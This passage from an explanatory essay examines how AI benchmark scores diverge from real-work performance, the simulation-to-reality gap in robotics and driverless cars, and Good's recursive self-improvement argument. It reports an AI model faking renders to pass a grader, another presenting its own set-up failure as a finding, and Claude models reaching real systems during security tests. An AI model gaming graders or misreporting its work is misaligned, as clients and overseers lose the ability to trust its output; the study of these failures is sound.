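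Training on tasks that resemble the test is harder to detect, because no specific answers leak. The clearest sign is a steep drop in performance when the format changes, as when GPT-5.6 did far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games than on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Epoch AI looked for a similar drop with Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly a decade old. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The researchers then had it play the sequel, released in 2026, and it won 35% at the hardest difficulty. That setting is easier than the original's (top players win about 95% of the time, compared with 85%), but the result suggests that Astra wasn't relying only on what it knew about the old game. However, the sequel resembles the original, so this is a fairly weak test.

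A model can also satisfy a grader without doing the job. One architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI, asked for a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of producing it from the 3D model. The Center's update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, points out that a judge has to open the 3D file to notice. An AI judge would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. Such fakes probably explain some of the difference, but the Center doesn't estimate how much.

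Faulty grading can raise scores even when the model doesn't cheat. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of this benchmark too. Experienced engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

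If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Other broken tasks have requirements that are missing from the instructions, but a model can still meet them by a lucky guess or because it has seen the answer. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

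A benchmark with no leaks and perfect grading may still lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a systematic review of tests for language models, found that roughly half of them test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. Only half came with reasons to think they measure what they should, and 38% reused older benchmarks or exams, which makes memorisation more likely. The institute gives the example of a medical exam, since passing exams is a small part of what doctors do. The review doesn't show that scores are generally too high, because a badly defined test can understate ability as well as overstate it, but it does mean that an employer may learn very little from a rising score for "reasoning".

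### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Benchmarks also leave out context that a person doing the job would have. A programmer on a project knows how the other contributors like code to look and which parts break easily. An automatic test usually checks only whether the program behaves correctly.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how this omission affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

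Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

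Missing context explains only some of the rejections. The maintainers often complained about style or the project's standards, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, and the tests should have caught those failures. METR also stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. It expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The result is therefore good evidence that the automatic score is misleading, but weaker evidence about what the models can't do.

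Test designers can put some of the missing standards into the test. Cognition, an AI company, did this with FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks whose solutions must be good enough for a production codebase. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for the hardest part: 29.3% for Fable 5, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. These scores are far below those on the older programming tests.

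### How a score can fall short of the ability

Flawed tests can reject correct code as well as accept incorrect code. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the problem statement never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

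That proportion of the 138 problems is 82, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers might therefore have had trouble scoring much above 84%, however good it was. When the best score was 80.9%, flaws in the benchmark could have caused most of the remaining failures.

Mathematics tests have similar flaws. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Correcting them raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. However, Stanford University (2025) describes research in which flawed questions distorted the ranking, promoting weaker models and penalising better ones.

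Results also depend on the software around the model. The Decoder reports an analysis by Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied from 74% to 80% depending on the test settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the program that runs the agent and supplies its tools changed the score by up to 11 percentage points. An apparent five-point improvement in a model may therefore come only from a better set-up.

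Safety filters can also hide ability. Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses some requests or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason, and that the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%, which means a score from that test is really a score for Opus. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that when Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with an additional cybersecurity filter, the model got 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points less than in June. Its scores on professional tasks other than programming hardly changed. The lower score is the relevant one for a company that uses the public model, because it can't remove the filter, but that score understates what the underlying network can do.

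No single correction, such as taking 20 points off every score, can account for these errors, because a model can gain ten points from leaked answers, lose ten to faulty tests, and end up with an accurate score by accident.

### The Remote Labor Index

The alternative is to give AI real work and have people judge it. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought finished projects from many of them, and added others from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, any files the worker needs, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

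Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the evaluators accept the AI's work.

The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is less reassuring when nearly all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. A better reason to trust the evaluators is that they could compare the AI's version with the professional's and had to justify each verdict in writing.

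By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%:

| System | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Because there were so few projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%, which is still well above the rate in October. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which may be due to chance.

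The testing setup improved along with the models. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety used agent programs that software developers use every day, added the ability to click and type in ordinary applications, and installed more than 30 professional programs for design, video, sound and other work. Agents had up to 24 hours for each project. Because the Center had found that agents' assessments of their own work were too favorable, a separate critic agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The rise since October must come partly from these changes and partly from better networks.

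Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models. The Center explained that Fable 5 costs more per token and would have exceeded the smaller budget on most projects. The difference seems fair for testing what each model can do, but less fair for comparing value. If every project had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing for Fable 5, which is more than the average freelancer charged, and $600 for Opus 4.8. Actual spending was lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but none of these figures include the cost of finding out which projects were acceptable.

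Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes physical work, work whose results take a long time to judge (such as improving a site's position in search results), programming that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, and projects that require dealing with people. Excluding some programming probably makes AI look worse, since programming is what it does best. But excluding contact with clients probably makes it look better, because every brief contains enough information to finish the job, and the agent never has to discover that a client who asked for a logo wanted something else. The index therefore tests whether AI can do long and varied work to a professional standard, but it covers only part of what makes freelance work open-ended.

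Length isn't the main obstacle in the freelance projects, so their greater length doesn't fully explain the gap between results on them and on GDPval. In programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but on these projects the success rate doesn't fall as human working time rises. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

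Human judges are expensive, so the Center tried to replace them with an AI agent that opens and inspects the files. The Center adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about as much work from four earlier systems as the human judges, who accepted 3.3%. The agent was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, more than twice the share that people accepted, and its error on GPT-5.5 was even larger. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

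The failure matters for training as well as testing, because a model trained by reinforcement learning with a judge like this one as the reward would probably learn to produce work that looks finished to someone who doesn't open the files. GDPval has a milder version of the problem. Its automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

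Fable 5 has had two successors since, so the best rate today is probably higher than 15.8%. But the Center looked closely at three of Fable 5's projects, a ring, an advertisement and a floor plan, and thought no client would accept any of them as finished work. The ring, for example, was much better than earlier AI attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

Agents' Last Exam, a wider test from the University of California, Berkeley, had similar results in the same month. It covers jobs in more than 50 industries. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25%, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) puts the success rate at about one task in four. The two tests use different tasks and grading methods, so the higher figure here doesn't mean that these jobs are easier to automate than freelance ones.

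Both results predate GPT-6 Astra, which appears to be considerably better at operating ordinary software, one of the weakest skills of the agents in the freelance test. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may also do much better on freelance projects, but inferring this from its OSWorld score assumes that benchmark gains carry over to real work, which is the point in dispute.

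### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where it could judge the results by the standards it uses for its staff. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, had already tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task he gave it. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Stewart reports that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

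Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements in a rubric for a human employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Hong and colleagues say that every one of these pieces of work would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it, so 65% doesn't mean two-thirds of the way to automation. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and models tend to meet the easier ones, so the last third may be the hardest.

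Somebody also has to find the AI's mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions might have believed it, and checking the set-up would have taken much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

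The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch AI designer who did the same task made a simple, clear one. Critics of networks would predict this pattern, and it is better evidence for their view than a low average score, which could have many causes.

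The researchers had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task makes the final set a little harder for AI than the work itself.

In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test covered only a few tasks from one unusual employer, and a new employee would normally get feedback before anyone gave up on them. Still, the models look much more capable on Epoch's index of benchmarks than on its test of real work.

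### Whether AI makes programmers faster

AI doesn't have to do a whole job to be useful, so another way to measure its value is by how much time it saves its users. METR tested this in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified on their own, so METR and most other experts had expected AI to help.

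One developer in the trial writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that well-defined tasks seemed suitable for the study, while large, open-ended ones were hard to describe and were left out, although AI might have saved more time on those. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that AI fails at open-ended work.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

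The real savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR found that 30% to 50% of the participants were holding back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. (It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped.)

A trial could greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Using AI for everything would reduce the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withheld the two long tasks, the measured saving would be 10%. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the error, but it considers its data very weak evidence for the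 size of the saving.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents participants from holding back the most suitable tasks. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so the pilot provides little evidence about work with unclear goals.

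Savings on individual tasks can also be lost inside a company. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised software output. When firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) similarly reports that AI increases the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. The maintainers' judgments in METR's other study probably help explain this. If half of the code that passes its tests still isn't good enough, reviewers have to find that half, and producing more code doesn't make them faster at it.

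### The level of the gap and its trend

The gap between benchmark scores and results on real work is currently too large for scores to be taken at face value. It is a large mistake to read 80% on a programming benchmark as meaning that AI can do 80% of programming, and the mistake is probably larger for work that depends on judgement. The direction in which the gap is moving has different implications than its current size for the premise that success on specified tasks doesn't carry over.

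But a large gap is compatible with a good deal carrying over. If nothing did, there would be no reason for networks that improved on benchmarks to improve on freelance work as well, and they clearly have. An agent could hardly have published an iPhone app, either. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 both on the hardest part of FrontierCode and on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that a demanding enough benchmark can track real work fairly well. (Two models on two tests could agree by coincidence, of course.)

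Results on real work can improve while falling further behind benchmark scores. If a benchmark score rises from 40% to 80% and the success rate on real work rises from 10% to 30%, the success rate has tripled, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 50. METR found signs of this in its study of maintainers, whose scores for the models rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, though, and when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with a gap that is widening, closing or staying the same.

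Once a benchmark score gets close to 100%, the gap between it and results on real work can hardly widen, so a narrowing gap after that point isn't evidence that the benchmark has become a better guide. The results on real work are a safer guide. On the Remote Labor Index, the best rate rose about sixfold in less than a year. That rise is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't do such projects at all, though the doubters are right if they mean that networks can't do most of them yet.

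They also argue that the rise could come from training on similar work. Companies can hire freelancers too, and a developer that trains its models on thousands of similar commissions has turned them into specified tasks. The index keeps 230 of its projects private, which protects it from leaked answers but not from this kind of training. How a model learned to draw a floor plan doesn't matter to a customer who wants one, but it would matter for new kinds of work, where there are no old commissions to learn from. The freelance results can't show how well networks would do on such work.

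A trend for open-ended work alone, such as Epoch AI's research planning, would be the most informative, but there isn't yet enough data to draw one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Progress on open-ended work may also look slow until shortly before it matters. In the example with ten requirements, a model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all ten in 60% of cases, while a model that meets each one 99% of the time meets all ten in 90%. An employer would see years of drafts that need correcting, and then, within a few model releases, most drafts would need no correction.

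## When systems trained in simulation meet the physical world and live systems

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started by making random moves and was trained without any human games of Go. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing one-hour games without a break more than 550 years. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

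This method is called self-play. The program's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone would. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result, so the next game starts with a slightly stronger network. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too hard or too easy.

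Self-play was enough for Go and chess because a program can simulate both games perfectly. A stone on a simulated board captures exactly the stones it would capture on a wooden one, and a few pages of code cover everything that can happen in either game.

Even so, self-play can leave blind spots. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge stones arranged in a ring, a pattern that probably rarely came up when KataGo played itself. An amateur then learned the technique and used it to beat top programs.

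### Friction, weather and people

A few pages of code cannot cover the physical world. A block on a tray tilted at 30 degrees slides if the coefficient of friction is below about 0.58, so it stays put at 0.60 and slides off at 0.55. A little dust or moisture can change the coefficient by that much, so a simulator with a small error in this one number can predict the wrong outcome.

Weather changes many things at once. Rain makes a road slippery, puts drops on the camera lens and makes pedestrians run. A driving simulator has to get all these effects right together, though it doesn't have to forecast rain.

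People are even harder to simulate, because nobody has equations for them and they react to what the machine does. Self-play is also less reliable when the players have to cooperate than in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, where a perfect strategy is safe against any opponent. For example, two copies of a driving program might learn that flashing the headlights means "you go first" and never crash into each other, then meet a human driver who takes it to mean "I'm coming through".

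Hanabi is a card game in which the players win or lose together. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found that programs trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with partners from separate runs of the same training, because each run had produced its own conventions.

### How the reality gap arises

The reality gap is the loss of performance when a system trained in a simulator is used in the physical world. It usually arises in four steps:

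1. Engineers build a simulator that leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong.
2. Training finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward in that simulator, including behaviour that works only because of the errors.
3. On the real robot, the same action has a slightly different result.
4. The robot is now in a situation that its training rarely covered, so its next action is worse, and the errors build up.

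Suppose a robot has to lift a 300-gram mug between two fingers, and earns more reward for a gentler grip. The mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If each finger presses with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, the fingers can support a weight of up to 2μN. The simulator sets μ to 0.8, so the robot learns to press with about 1.9 newtons per finger, just above the minimum. If the true value is 0.4, that grip supports only about half the weight, and the mug falls. Rewarding a gentler grip had removed the safety margin that could have made up for the simulator's error.

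Timing can also cause a gap between simulation and the physical world. Hickok (2026) notes in *SO-101 Bench* that tests of language-model agents on simulated robots commonly pause the simulator while the model computes. In the physical world, a falling mug keeps falling while the model computes, so serial speed matters a great deal there.

### Four remedies

One remedy is to randomise the simulator. If μ varies between 0.3 and 1 during training, the robot has to press with 4.9 newtons to be sure of lifting the mug, which is also enough at the true value of 0.4. But that much force may crush a paper cup. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot can keep its success rate after leaving the simulator and still exceed safe force limits. A network with memory can do better by detecting that the mug is slipping and tightening the grip.

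OpenAI tested randomisation in 2018 with a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. It trained the network only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 100 years, while varying the friction, the weights of objects and much else. A run ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or completed 50 turns. The median run completed all 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the physical hand. When the network was trained without randomisation, the median on the physical hand was zero.

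If every turn was equally difficult, a median of 13 means that the physical hand succeeded at about 95% of turns, compared with at least 98.6% in simulation. The gap looks small for one turn and large for a long task. (OpenAI made only ten runs with each network on the physical hand, and they varied widely.)

Another remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements. An engineer who measures μ as 0.4 can train the robot to press with a little over 3.7 newtons, which is enough to lift the mug but not enough to damage the cup. *GASE* (2026) describes a system that automatically reconstructs real scenes inside a simulator. Robots trained in these copies succeeded in more than 60% of real trials, within 10% of the rate for robots trained on real data.

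Engineers can also replace the hand-written physics with a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary simulator keeps an explicit record of where everything is, while a world model's record is implicit in the network. A world model can learn how things behave that are hard to write equations for, such as cloth. But its predictions can also be wrong. Hickok cites research in which released world models often predicted success for attempts that had failed. A robot that practised in such a model would be rewarded for some failures, such as dropping a mug.

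The remaining remedy is to train the system further on real trials. In 2019 Stephen James and colleagues at Google trained a robot entirely in simulation to pick up objects, and it succeeded 70% of the time with unfamiliar real ones. After 5,000 real attempts it reached 91%, slightly better than an earlier system that had needed 580,000.

### Robots in 2026

Hickok measured the gap between simulation and the physical world for recent networks. He built a detailed simulation of a cheap 3D-printed arm and its surroundings, with tasks such as placing a spool between a whistle and a roll of tape. He ran five control systems with the same weights in the simulator and on the physical arm. None had been trained on real data from his set-up. The simulator overestimated every system's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but ranked the five in the correct order.

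In the best system, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to control the arm and leaves the grasping to a network trained for robots. The system succeeded in 83.2% of the full simulated test and in 29 of 45 trials (64%) on the physical arm, with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The simulated and physical trials were not the same, and with only 45 physical trials, the 64% could be off by 14 points either way. The grasping network alone succeeded in 24 of the 45.

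A simulator that ranks systems correctly is useful for choosing among them even if its scores are too high. But Hickok also cites a study in which an older simulator, well known for predicting rankings, did poorly when researchers checked it against new real trials.

A simulator can also understate how well a system works in reality. *X2Real* (2026) reports that a network trained only on real data put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf 70% of the time in reality but never in the simulator. Sometimes the difference comes from the scoring. In one comparison in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), people judged by eye whether the physical robot had aligned things well enough, while the simulator applied a fixed tolerance. A simulated robot kept refining the alignment until it ran out of turns.

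Robots are still far behind people at harder physical tasks. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested robots on 18 real tasks, and the best network succeeded 12.8% of the time. People controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time, so the problem was the control, not the hardware. This somewhat supports Brooks, who wanted researchers to start with robots in ordinary rooms.

General-purpose models have begun to carry something over from simulators to physical machines. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a network known mainly for its work with text and code, operate a robot that presses lift buttons. The model finished faster on the physical robot when it was given a record of one successful attempt in simulation. There were only three trials per condition, and Dong and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company that trained the model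 knows whether its training included robotics data.

### Lee's argument about simulation

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, journalist Timothy Lee argues that the need for real data undermines some predictions of superintelligence. People who make these predictions often cite chess, where programs kept improving long after they had passed every human, but Lee thinks they draw the wrong conclusion from it. His central claim, as quoted by a reader of Understanding AI, is that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation." An AI could practise surgery a billion times in a simulator, but it would learn only what the simulator's builders already knew about patients. Learning more requires operating on real patients and waiting for them to heal, which a faster computer can't speed up.

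The best reply is that real data may be necessary, but not in huge amounts. One measurement of friction can support a billion simulated grasps, and the 2019 robot needed less than 1% of the usual real-world practice. A randomised simulator doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the range of conditions it covers includes the real ones.

Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous variety of videos. Waymo's model can generate scenes that would be nearly impossible to record in useful numbers, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It produces the signals that the car's cameras and laser sensors would receive.

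A convincing simulated tornado may not be accurate, though, and Waymo can't check it against many real ones. Another reader of Understanding AI similarly worried that a model simulating the world for another AI might treat scenes from books and films as fact.

Lee is right that simulation can't replace real data, but we can't tell from this how much real data is enough. One of his critics in the comments agreed that a superintelligence would still need outside data, and disagreed mainly about how much better than people it would be at using that data. The amount needed probably varies by subject. A few measurements let us predict a lot in mechanics, where the laws are known, but they don't let us predict much about how customers will react to a product nobody has sold before.

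### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest test so far of whether systems that practise in simulation can cope with the physical world. Waymo compared its cars' crash record over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 82% lower, and their rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

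Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, also found fewer crashes, with a rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the results by city.

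| Area | Waymo's analysis: fewer injury crashes | IIHS: lower crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 82% | 68% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

The studies count different crashes and use different human baselines, which evidently matters a lot in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and the adjusted rate for San Francisco is more than three times Phoenix's. The exact percentage is uncertain, but in both studies the cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in every city.

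Waymo's human baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so its cars may have a smaller advantage over a careful driver. The baseline leaves out freeways, and the cities in the comparison get hardly any snow.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated it and began returning to freeways on June 25.

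The problem came back on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. After the ban, it suspended driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed lanes and some hadn't stayed stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

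The suspension supports the critics of simulation in one respect. The cars failed where people had temporarily changed the rules with cones, signs and gestures, and the first correction didn't work in all the later cases. A human driver would usually understand what an arrangement of cones was for, even without having seen it before. The suspension doesn't contradict the 82%, which compares the cars with people on ordinary streets.

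Waymo relies heavily on simulation, real driving and human support. In February 2026 it reported billions of virtual miles, at least ten times its nearly 200 million real miles without a driver. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company prepared for freeways on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, where it varied the behaviour of its own car and of others. Nobody has published a comparison with a version that never used simulation, so simulation's contribution is unknown.

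The cars get limited human support. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, so they can't have been driving the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports the company's statement that remote staff give advice and don't steer, and that only a team in the United States can move a car, which must already have stopped. Companies say their cars ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Waymo's remedy for the construction zones in June included more remote assistance and better advance information about planned closures, so people did some of the work the network couldn't yet do reliably.

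### Live computer systems

Computer systems, like Go, are easier to simulate accurately than roads. A practice copy of an operating system is itself an operating system, so a command can have exactly the same effect in a test as on a company's computers. This largely removes the gap between simulation and reality, although people using the real system may still do unexpected things.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The skills a model uses in a test can therefore work outside it, even when nobody intends them to.

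## What the two doubts imply for predictions of superintelligence

### Good's argument in steps

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, because design is one of those activities. It could build an even better designer, which could build a better one still. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Current versions of the argument usually start with a machine that is better than people at AI research but not necessarily at anything else. These versions depend on four premises, and each doubt gives reasons to question them.

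| Premise | Doubt about speed | Doubt about networks |
|---|---|---|
| People will build a machine that does AI research better than they do | Fast chips don't supply the program | Research is open-ended, and networks are good only at specified tasks |
| That machine will design a better one, which will design a better one still | A faster mind isn't a better mind | It can improve only what a program can score |
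| The steps will follow one another quickly | Fast thinkers still have to wait for experiments | Where no program can score the result, people have to judge it |
| Skill at AI research will lead to skill at nearly all other cognitive work | Other fields need slow experiments of their own | Skill at specified tasks won't carry over |

Two of the objections about speed are now much weaker. Training now produces programs that nobody could have written by hand, and a fast human-level mind could spend its time designing a better mind, which a fast dog could not do. The objection about experiments is stronger because it applies even to a machine far more intelligent than any person.

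When machines build their own successors, progress speeds up only if the machines improve faster than the work gets harder. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to build its successor. If every successor takes the same amount of work, the next steps take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and the whole series fits into 24 months. If the work doubles each time, every step takes 12 months. If it triples each time, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

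A fixed delay rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but it still allows rapid growth. If training and testing a new machine always takes at least three months, the time between doublings in speed shrinks to three months and stays there, so the machines would still double in speed four times a year.

Superintelligence might even arrive without better designs, a possibility that Legg, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered in a June 2026 paper, *From AGI to ASI*. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, they imagine 1,000 copies of a human-level AI, with the number growing tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million copies, sharing what they learn and thinking a hundred times faster than people. That many copies might well reach the paper's threshold for superintelligence, which is roughly what tens of thousands of experts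 could do in ten years.

However, most of that labour adds throughput. A hundred million researchers can pursue many lines of inquiry at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, nearly all of them will have to wait.

### Thinkism and the reply to it

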